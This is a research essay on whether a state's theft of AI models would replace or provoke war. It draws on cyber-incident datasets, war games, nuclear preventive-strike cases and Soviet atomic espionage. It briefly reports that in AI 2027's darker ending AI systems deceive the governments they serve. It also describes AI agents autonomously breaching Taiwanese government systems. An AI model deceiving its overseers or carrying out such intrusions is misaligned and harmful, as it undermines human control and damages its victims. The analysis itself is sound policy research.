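The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that policymakers should lower or abandon their hopes that cyber operations will offer a way to de-escalate a crisis. It notes that no two nuclear powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with surveys and games, but these can't show how a president would react to a real intrusion during a confrontation over Taiwan.

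### What this suggests about a victim of theft

If people are reluctant to bomb a country that has damaged them by hacking, they should be even more reluctant to bomb one that has only copied files. A government that discovered the theft of a model would therefore probably respond first by expelling the intruders, imposing sanctions or hacking the thief in return, and it seems unlikely to start a war out of anger alone.

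But these experiments leave out the main reason a leader might attack a thief. Green and Purple had similar military strength, and neither stood to become permanently dominant if the other did nothing. In Bas and Coe's model, described earlier, the leader attacks because it expects the technology to spread and its advantage to disappear, regardless of the damage it has already suffered.

That may partly explain why Intelligence Rising is so much more violent, since its players know that a theft on the last turn can decide who controls the world's most powerful technology. If so, a victim would probably tolerate the theft of an ordinary commercial model but might not tolerate the theft of one it thought would decide the race. The comparison is rough, because the games also differ from the surveys in their players, rules and length.

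The leading state would also need some hope that force could undo the theft. Once the thief has made several copies, bombing one data centre won't remove them all. The leading state could still try to destroy the chips the thief needs to run the model, but it would be attacking a nuclear power for a temporary gain. The moment just before a theft is more dangerous in this respect, because an attack might still prevent the theft.

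### How access can embolden the intruder

Another experiment suggests that the greater danger of hacking may be its effect on the hacker. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, and played one mild crisis and one severe one.

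Schneider and colleagues varied whether a team had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable, which produced four groups. Many scholars had predicted that vulnerable teams would be the most dangerous, because a government that might lose control of its missiles has reason to use them early.

The vulnerable teams were not immediately inclined to fire first, but some raised the risk of an accidental launch by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the decision. Teams that could hack their rival were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces.

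A lagging state that has hacked into a leading AI laboratory might make the same mistake. Its leaders could believe they understood the project well enough to cripple it with one well-timed attack, and choose sabotage or a strike over continued theft. If the result applies to AI, successful spying could make the lagging state more aggressive even while giving it the technology it wants.

The analogy is limited because hacking nuclear command systems could give a state an advantage in a war, while hacking a laboratory could give it a copy of something valuable. A state that had hacked a laboratory would also have a good reason to keep quiet, because it would probably lose its access if it became openly aggressive. Both effects could operate at once, and the experiment can't show which would be stronger.

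### A story in which theft comes first

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. In the story, China steals the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage because China has isolated its computers from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and American officials later plan for possible strikes on Chinese data centres.

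This sequence resembles the opening section's second possible answer, that theft comes first and conflict follows. Stealing the model brings China closer to the Americans, but they have more computing power and soon pull ahead again. China then has to worry about their next model, which is better protected. The theft has gained China a few months and made the Americans more hostile.

The two countries still do not go to war in the story. It has two endings, and the governments reach an agreement in both, though in the darker one the AI systems that arrange the agreement are deceiving them. The middle of the story could therefore support the view that theft leads to war, but the endings do not.

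None of this is evidence about what China or the United States would do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story is therefore better informed than most fiction, but it includes the theft because they thought it plausible. If they took the idea partly from war games, the story also can't count as independent confirmation of those games' results.

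The story is useful because a reader can change one of its assumptions, such as how many chips China has or how far the Americans retaliate, and see where events would change. It sets its main events in 2027, which was the authors' single most likely year for them, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### What a useful forecast would ask

Separate forecasts of theft and war would reveal little about whether one replaces the other. For example, forecasters might give a 60% chance that China steals a leading American model by 2030 and a 5% chance that the two countries go to war by then (both numbers are invented).

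| Chance of war if the theft happens | Chance of war if it doesn't | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7% | 2% | 5% |

We would expect the first row if theft replaced war and the last if theft caused it. All three rows fit the same pair of forecasts, so to tell them apart we would have to ask forecasters for the chance of war in each case separately.

Even then, the answers could mislead, because theft and war are both more likely when relations are bad. Forecasters might expect more war after a theft even if they thought the theft itself made war less likely. It would be better to ask them what difference a successful theft would make with relations held fixed. For instance, they could imagine a crisis in which American intelligence expects China to attack a data centre, then estimate the chance of an attack twice, first supposing that China had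 copied the latest model the month before, and then supposing that it had tried and failed.

Forecasts of theft are also harder to check than forecasts of war, because a successful theft might stay secret for years and the victim might prefer not to announce it. A forecasting question that counted only confirmed thefts would understate how often they happened. It might also overstate how often theft led to conflict, because a government that plans to retaliate has a reason to make the theft public.

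## Statistics on cyber operations and preventive attacks

Researchers have also counted what states have actually done. Some keep lists of known cyber operations, and others have collected the cases in which one state bombed, or seriously considered bombing, another's nuclear programme. None of these cases comes from an AI race, but nuclear weapons are probably the closest precedent for a technology that states would use force to keep from a rival.

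### What states do when they hack each other

Valeriano and Jensen, whose survey the previous section described, also maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset with Ryan Maness and others. It lists publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. According to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the dataset contains 433 incidents, each of which may include many intrusions. Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents and simple disruption 28%. Only 10.7%, or about 46 incidents, did more serious damage to the target's systems.

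The researchers score each incident from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for massive loss of life. A few scored 5 or 6, and none scored higher. The victim made a concession in only 2.8% of cases, or about 12. An earlier version of the dataset had 266 incidents and also about 12 concessions, so the 167 new incidents seem to have added hardly any. Hacking is evidently a poor way to force a rival to change its policy, but a thief doesn't need the victim to agree to anything.

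The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a separate list of cyber operations since 2005 that it suspects were state-sponsored. Its *Cyber Operations Tracker* names 34 suspected sponsors, but China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77% of the operations. Segal and Grigsby's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* classifies 20 of the 28 operations in 2017 as espionage and five as sabotage or the destruction of data.

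These published totals don't show how many operations led to a military response. Most known responses to the more serious attacks were diplomatic or involved further hacking. When Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iranian diplomats instead. In 2020 Israel answered an Iranian operation by hacking a port (Segal and Fairman, 2020, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*). A rare exception was Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

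More recent figures show that countries hack in different ways. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project that also counts operations by criminal gangs, recorded 179 operations against targets in the European Union in 2025 and 480 elsewhere. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that over 69% of the operations attributed to Russian actors included some disruption. In April 2025, for example, hackers linked to Russia opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for hours.

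Chinese groups concentrate on espionage and breaking into systems without doing anything visible. China is the country most likely to be behind in an AI race, so this record fits the expectation that it would steal. But Rottinger and colleagues think the quiet break-ins may be preparation for later attacks.

### What the counts leave out

Estimates of the number of cyber operations run from thousands to billions a year, according to EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict*. Much of the difference comes from what people count. Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.63 million attempted intrusions into government networks per day in 2025, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). That is about 960 million in a year, compared with EuRepoC's 659 operations for the whole world.

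Public lists probably understate how much of state hacking is theft, because spies try to leave no trace, while everyone notices when a bank's computers stop working. The lists also depend on what companies and governments choose to publish. The Council on Foreign Relations says its own list over-reports attacks on countries where English is widely spoken. EuRepoC may record a Chinese campaign against thousands of organisations as a single operation, which makes China look less active than it is.

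It can take months to work out who was responsible for a cyber operation. When hackers attacked the French television channel TV5 Monde in 2015, investigators first blamed a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, and French intelligence suspected Russia only later. Some Chinese state hackers may now use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to make their spying look like ordinary crime.

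Analysts sometimes identify a hacker partly by asking which government would have wanted the operation. This is sensible in a single case, but it can bias statistics. If analysts are quicker to blame a country's rivals, that partly explains the finding that rivals hack each other most.

Public datasets omit thefts that nobody discovered, and this gap matters more than an inaccurate total when judging whether theft replaces war. To find out whether a successful theft made a state less likely to attack, a researcher has to know that the theft happened and what the thief got. Undiscovered thefts are also the most likely to have reassured a government.

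### Whether hacking takes the place of force

Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, tested whether states substitute hacking for military force. They combined the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset with a standard list of military disputes to study rival states between 2000 and 2010. States generally did not use less force when they hacked or soon afterwards, as they would have if hacking replaced force. Nor did hacking and force generally occur together. States mostly used the two independently.

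Part of the reason is that hackers need a long time to find a way into a system, so commanders struggle to coordinate them with troops. Hacking and force also serve different aims, in line with the earlier distinction between acquisition and denial. Hackers are good at stealing technology and gathering intelligence, but a state that wants to take territory or cripple an enemy's military still has to send its forces across the border.

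Kostyuk and Gartzke found that a country becomes more likely to take part in cyber conflict, and less likely to take part in conventional conflict, as its internet access grows. They call this "indirect substitution" and explain it by the falling value of land compared with information. Hacking can therefore become more common while fighting becomes rarer, even if no hack prevents a war. Internet access tends to rise with wealth, and Gartzke's earlier work linked economic development to fewer military disputes, so it is hard to tell how much the internet itself contributes.

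The study covers only 11 years and omits any theft that stayed secret. It could therefore have missed a modest effect of hacking on war, though it would have been less likely to miss a strong one.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some analysts expected it to pressure Kyiv by hacking instead of invading, while others expected huge cyberattacks alongside an invasion. Kostyuk and Gartzke argued a few months into the war, in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022), that both predictions had failed. In January 2022, hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, and Microsoft found destructive software on government computers before it could do serious harm. On the day of the invasion, an attack disabled much of a satellite network that the Ukrainian military relied on. It also cut off thousands of German wind turbines but had little effect on the fighting.

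*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) found much the same in earlier fighting in Ukraine and Syria. It reports that cyberattacks in Ukraine had no discernible effect on what soldiers did, and that hackers struggled even to respond to battlefield events.

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that hacking doesn't replace a war over territory. It is much weaker evidence about an AI race, because Russia wanted land and control over the government in Kyiv, and it couldn't have gained either by stealing files.

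Hacking may increase once a war starts, but the effect is uneven. American-led operations against Iran began on 28 February 2026. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) for the first quarter found no measurable change in attacks on the United States. In the second quarter, EuRepoC found an increase, which it linked to the war, though the total rose only from 45 operations to 51.

### Spying as usual, and how AI agents could change it

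The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020) that states hack mainly to steal secrets and use them to get ahead of each other, as spies always have. He thinks it is a mistake to see most cyber operations as warfare. According to RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, he expects this contest to include sabotage and covert action but seldom to become armed conflict.

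If Rovner is right, states will treat the theft of AI models much like other spying, and victims will usually tolerate it. But governments that spied on each other have also gone to war with each other. His theory therefore supports the prediction that theft will happen much more strongly than the prediction that theft would prevent a war.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Michael Warner argue instead that cyber operations can produce strategic results without a war, according to an Institute for Defense Analyses comparison of the two schools. On their account, a long series of thefts could let a lagging state catch up, which comes closer to supporting the claim that theft would substitute for war. But the leading state might foresee this and stop treating each theft as minor.

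Both schools base their views on what human hackers have managed so far. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers couldn't predict the results with confidence, they had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they lacked enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI agents, which can pursue goals with some autonomy, to help attackers mainly by making up for the shortage of experts.

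One early sign of this is an intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026, described by Lee, in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but reported no disruption. The agents evidently did work that would otherwise have needed skilled people, but the result was still espionage, well short of the strategic damage Sulmeyer has in mind.

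Better AI agents would make AI models easier to steal. They might also let a state cripple a rival's data centres remotely, in which case hacking could replace bombing as a way to hold back the rival's AI development. But the mild responses to past cyberattacks would be a poor guide to how a state would react, because most of those attacks did little damage. A government that lost its power grid or its main AI project to hackers might well respond with force.

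### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. The table groups the main cases. Those up to 2007 come from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

| Date | Attacker and target | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies: heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | During a war | Bombing in 1943 delayed production by a few months |
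| 1980 | Iran: Iraq's Osirak reactor | During a war | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel: Osirak | Peacetime | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq: Iran's Bushehr power plant | During a war | Varying damage in several raids |
| 1991 | United States: many Iraqi sites | During a war | Some sites badly damaged, others missed |
| 1993 and 1998 | United States, with Britain in 1998: Iraqi sites | After the 1991 war | Enrichment work set back in 1993 |
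| 2007 | Israel: Syrian reactor at al-Kibar | Peacetime | Reactor heavily damaged |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States: Iranian sites | Start of an air war | Major facilities hit; Iran retaliated |
| 2026 | United States and Israel: Iranian sites | Start of a new war | Nuclear-related sites among many targets |

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied what leads to such attacks by collecting all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They included strikes that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. India, for example, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Including these cases gave them more to analyse, since actual strikes are rare.

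A state was more likely to attack another state, or consider attacking it, if the two had already fought, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. Another team reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for earlier violent conflict (an estimate of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006), but did not check whether the result would hold under different assumptions.

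These findings fit an American attack on China's AI programme better than a Chinese attack on America's. The two countries fought in Korea, and their interests diverge. But every country without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike was undemocratic, and the United States is not an autocracy. If the pattern carried over to AI, the danger would be greatest in the situation Stokes considers, where China is ahead and Washington is deciding whether to intervene.

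Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. This result is hard to apply to the United States and China because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's case histories also show governments worrying about the consequences of a strike. American officials held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Fear of retaliation can evidently stop some strikes even if the statistics show no general effect.

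The strikes on Iran later tested the theory. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack less likely than the press suggested, largely because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. By the time Israel attacked in June 2025, the two had exchanged missile fire twice in the previous year. The attack is therefore more consistent with their theory, that past fighting makes such strikes more likely, than with their 2012 forecast.

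They also doubted that bombing Iran would work. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work at one main site, but Iran had spread its programme out and might have hidden parts of it. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* describes the 2025 campaign as having destroyed Iran's nuclear capacities. Briefly's *Iran Cyber Front* reports that American and Israeli aircraft were again hitting nuclear-related facilities eight months later, which suggests that the first campaign had left the attackers still concerned.

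Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists and claimed responsibility. Researchers at Georgia Tech who study the targeting of nuclear scientists conclude that it may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end one, and that it could make a country want the bomb more.

### Stuxnet and the strikes it postponed

The best example of hacking in place of force is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The United States and Israel allegedly built it together. Kostyuk and Gartzke treat it as an exception to their general finding, because the two governments used it as an alternative to Israeli air strikes. Stuxnet is better evidence of substitution than any count of incidents, because an attack was under serious discussion and a cyber operation replaced it.

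Stuxnet was sabotage, and its makers took nothing they needed from Iran. It also only postponed the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, which Israel and the United States carried out 15 years later. If AI develops as quickly as some strategists expect, even a much shorter delay could decide a race.

The attackers' motives also limit what these cases can show about theft. The United States and Israel carried out most of the strikes in the table, and both had nuclear weapons for most of this period, though Israel has never confirmed it. They could not have made themselves safer by copying Iraqi or Iranian technology. In an AI race, the lagging state would want the leader's technology, so stealing it might satisfy that state.

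A few states that were behind have considered attacking. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1967 crisis. Libya wanted to attack Dimona in 1981 and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested. Neither attack took place, and there is no sign that theft was the reason.

### Did any target have nuclear weapons?

None of the target countries in the table had nuclear weapons at the time. Iraq and Iran have both targeted Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, but during wars that were already under way. Iraq fired Scud missiles at it during the 1991 Gulf War, which landed far away, and Iran targeted it in 2025 in retaliation for Israel's attack. Some Americans in the 1950s discussed striking the Soviet Union in peacetime, and Soviet leaders discussed striking China in 1969, but no government is known to have struck a nuclear-armed rival in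 peacetime.

This makes a Chinese or American strike on the other's AI project look unlikely, unless the attacker thought it could keep the strike limited. It also makes it almost impossible to test whether nuclear powers steal from each other's programmes instead of attacking them. If they never attack each other's programmes in peacetime, whether or not they steal, there are no attacks for theft to reduce.

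### Why many thefts and few wars prove little

In an invented example, 100 pairs of rivals each have five thefts and a 1% chance of war every year, and theft has no effect on war. Over ten years there would be 5,000 thefts and about 10 wars, or 500 thefts per war. If hacking became easier and thefts doubled, the ratio would rise to 1,000 to 1, but there would still be about 10 wars. Thefts also far outnumber wars in reality, but that would be true whether theft prevented wars, caused them or made no difference.

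The datasets on hacking can't properly test whether states steal technology instead of attacking, because they don't record which states were close to attacking. The nuclear cases do record this, but most of the attackers had no use for the target's technology. A fair test needs a state that was behind, wanted its rival's technology, and could have either stolen it or attacked the rival.

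## The race for the atomic bomb as a test case

The race for the atomic bomb comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Soviet Union was behind and stole a good deal of the American technology. American officials discussed going to war before the Soviet Union could catch up, and in the 1960s they considered bombing China's nuclear sites, but they did neither. If theft can take the place of war, we would expect to find some sign of it here.

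### What the Soviet spies obtained

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report which concluded that a bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the information was a trap.

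The most valuable material came later from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, and Ted Hall, an American who was 19 when he began spying, each gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. They also reported on ways to enrich uranium. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May supplied data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fewer than one in a thousand project employees were spies.

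An atomic bomb explodes when enough uranium or plutonium comes together to sustain a runaway chain reaction. The simplest design is a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would react too early in a gun and fizzle, so the Americans surrounded a ball of it with explosives that squeezed it from all sides. The amount needed falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter. This implosion design was much harder to devise than the gun, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first bomb.

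The Soviets had the design from two people, which made it unlikely that the Americans had planted it. This mattered to the Soviet scientists, who had reason to believe that Beria would have them shot if the first test failed. Someone who steals an AI model needs a second source less, because they can run the model to see whether it works, though not whether somebody has tampered with it.

The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of good uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the world's supply under Western control, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. A gun-type bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating enough of it from poor ore would have been slow and expensive. But poor ore was good enough for reactors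 that turn natural uranium into plutonium, and Soviet scientists learned from the stolen design how to make a plutonium bomb work.

His plan failed partly because of espionage, and partly because uranium turned out to be fairly common and the Soviet government was willing to search for it on a large scale. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in 1946 the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. Its scientists had already found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by their own account saved them a year in building their first reactor. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

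### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have done so without spying by 1951 or 1952. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spying saved them about two years.

Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the spies may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received so laboriously, though he concedes that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". By contrast, History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports a biographer's claim that Norwood, who passed on British secrets, brought the Soviet bomb forward by five years. The biographer was a friend of hers, and the article calls his book controversial.

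| Estimate | Time saved | First Soviet test without spying | Length of the American monopoly without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordin's lowest figure | None | 1949 | About 4 years |
| Federation of American Scientists | About 2 years | 1951 | About 6 years |
| Holloway | 2 to 3 years | 1951 or 1952 | 6 to 7 years |
| Norwood's biographer | 5 years | 1954 | About 9 years |

Holloway's figure is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation, but it seems the most plausible. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the theft probably saved some time. A saving of five years seems unlikely, given how good the Soviet physicists were. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had worked out by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design.

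The theft also couldn't speed up plutonium production, the slowest part of the work. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, first promised a bomb for 1947, but his team had to shut down its first production reactor for a year. The Soviet government considered the bomb two years late, although the US government was shocked that it had come so soon.

Good intelligence made little difference to the Soviet bomb effort until the Americans used the bomb. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when they were well informed about the Manhattan Project. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Stalin ordered an all-out effort on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

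By then anyone could read the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the project, published days after the bombing. Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and a checklist of problems to solve. Spies filled in what the Americans had left out, so it is hard to tell how much the Soviet Union learned from theft and how much from the report.

### Why it matters that the thieves were people

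Human agents did all this, and most were convinced communists who believed they were doing right. Hall approached the Soviets himself and said he wanted to keep them informed about American progress. A government that steals AI by hacking doesn't need someone like Hall. Its hackers can work from home, with little fear of prison or execution. They can copy far more in an afternoon than couriers carried out of the Manhattan Project in years, and they can try again if the owner shuts them out.

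But Fuchs understood the physics and could pick out what mattered. A hacker who copies a laboratory's files may get thousands of abandoned experiments along with the one that worked, without any explanation of which is which. A state would probably still want an insider, if only to tell its hackers where to look.

The victims may take a long time to find out in either case. Codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall from intercepted Soviet cables, but Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after the Soviet test. The United States never charged Hall, because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables. A fourth spy at the Manhattan Project, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Historians in the 1990s therefore judged the effect of the theft without knowing about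 all the spies.

### Sabotage and bombing during the war

The Allies used force against Germany's nuclear research, mainly at a Norwegian plant that made heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and make plutonium. In November 1942 British engineers tried to reach the plant by glider, but the gliders crashed and the Germans executed the survivors. Norwegian commandos got in the following February and blew up the equipment without firing a shot. The Germans had the plant working again within months.

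American bombers stopped production again in November 1943. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry, killing civilians on board. The campaign took four attempts, with help from Norwegians who knew the plant and the area.

The Allies could do all this without starting a war because they were already at war with Germany. They attacked the German bomb project because they feared it was ahead of theirs, but it was far behind. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Germany had essentially decided against building a bomb, and that its project probably involved only about 1,000 people. A government in an AI race could make the same mistake about a rival.

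One raid was also meant to hold back the Soviet Union. Near the end of the war, Groves had American aircraft bomb a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal, in an area the Soviet army was about to occupy. The Soviet Union got the expertise anyway. Nikolaus Riehl, the leading German expert on producing the metal, went there and helped set up a plant. He was the only German to receive the highest Soviet honour after the 1949 test.

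### American proposals for preventive war

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if Americans were realistic, they would destroy the capacity of any country outside their alliances that started to make atomic weapons. Gentile finds in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that this idea became widespread among American military planners, who tended to be cryptic about it because it clashed with the ideal that Americans never strike first.

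*Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who made the case outside the American government. Russell's position is still disputed. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to prevent one.

The proposals continued after the Soviet test. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg traces them up to 1954 and argues that they were far from fringe. The title refers to the American lead, which shrank every year. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. According to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under General James Doolittle proposed in 1953 that the United States attack the Soviet Union if it did not come to terms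 within two years. President Eisenhower quickly rejected the plan.

Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether America's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. Official policy did not rule out preventive war until late 1954.

Several things held the United States back from preventive war. President Truman thought it was wrong as well as foolish, and said, "You don't prevent anything but peace" (quoted in VPM's *Book Excerpt*, 2006). Such a war also looked unlikely to succeed. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. Holloway cites a later Russian study that concluded that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won the war.

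American leaders also thought they had more time. The New York Review of Books notes that in 1945 many in the West expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

### The plan to stop China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China to stop it from building an atomic bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy took the idea seriously. According to one of his officials, he talked about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the secretary of defense a list of options that ranged from sabotage and a naval blockade to conventional air attacks and a tactical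 nuclear weapon. In their covering note, they called overt force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved.

In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy in Moscow asked Nikita Khrushchev for help against China's nuclear program, although China was nominally a Soviet ally. Khrushchev showed no interest, and said that having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Kennedy's officials then discussed dropping Taiwanese commandos near the nuclear sites, though Kennedy asked whether China would shoot the planes down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

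Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did the most to weaken the case for an attack. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same. In April 1964 he compared four ways of attacking. He expected a successful attack to delay China's program by four or five years at most, after which China would rebuild underground. The United States might also miss important sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

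He was right to worry about missing something. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou and had succeeded there in January 1964, while American analysts believed the plant was behind schedule. They thought China would build a plutonium bomb and suspected that the reactor was at Baotou. A raid aimed mainly at Baotou would have left Lanzhou running.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test its atomic bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack, and he agreed. An election was weeks away, and he badly wanted to avoid a war with China. A last approach to the Soviet ambassador failed, and China tested the bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think Robert Johnson's studies may have helped dissuade the advisers from attacking, although they can't show that the president read them.

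Theft played no part in the American decision, because the United States had nothing to gain by copying China's technology. China had relied on its ally, the Soviet Union, which helped with its nuclear programme in the 1950s and promised it a sample bomb, but withdrew before delivering one. China did the rest of the work itself, which largely fits the fourth answer in the opening section.

### Whether theft kept the peace

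There is no sign that the Soviet Union would have attacked the United States if its spies had failed. It had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war with Germany, and in 1945 it had no practical way to strike American laboratories. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Stalin expected the next great war in 20 or 30 years and didn't think an American attack was imminent. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have ordered one with or without stolen designs. The theft replaced two or three years of Soviet research rather than an attack.

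Theft might still have kept the peace by deterring the Americans. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, partly to rule out a Western preventive war, but adds that the West was not inclined to start one. Washington held back before 1949 for reasons unrelated to Soviet bombs, and proposals for war continued for five years after the American monopoly ended. A larger Soviet arsenal must have made such a war less attractive by 1954, but the spies only helped this happen sooner.

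Secrecy may have mattered more. In Bas and Coe's model, the owner of a new weapon has most reason to attack when its rival is close to building its own. American leaders didn't recognise that moment because they thought a Soviet bomb was years away. If they had known in 1948 that Moscow had a working design from two sources and a reactor in operation, the people calling for an attack would have had a much stronger argument, though they would still have had to explain how the United States could win.

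When the Americans discovered the theft and its results, they responded without force. Nunn May's exposure in 1946 probably made them less willing to share control of atomic energy with an international body. The courts dealt with the spies they could convict. The United States responded to the loss of its lead by racing harder to regain it. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, along with a review of American strategy (*The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998)).

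The theft may also have contributed to the Korean War. Stalin at first refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, and Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that he did so partly because he now had a bomb to deter the Americans. His other reasons included the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea. But if the spies gave him the bomb two or three years early, they may have helped start a war that would otherwise have come later or not at all. That is the opposite of what we would expect if theft substituted for war, and it happened even though the two rivals never attacked each other's nuclear programmes.

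### How far the comparison with AI goes

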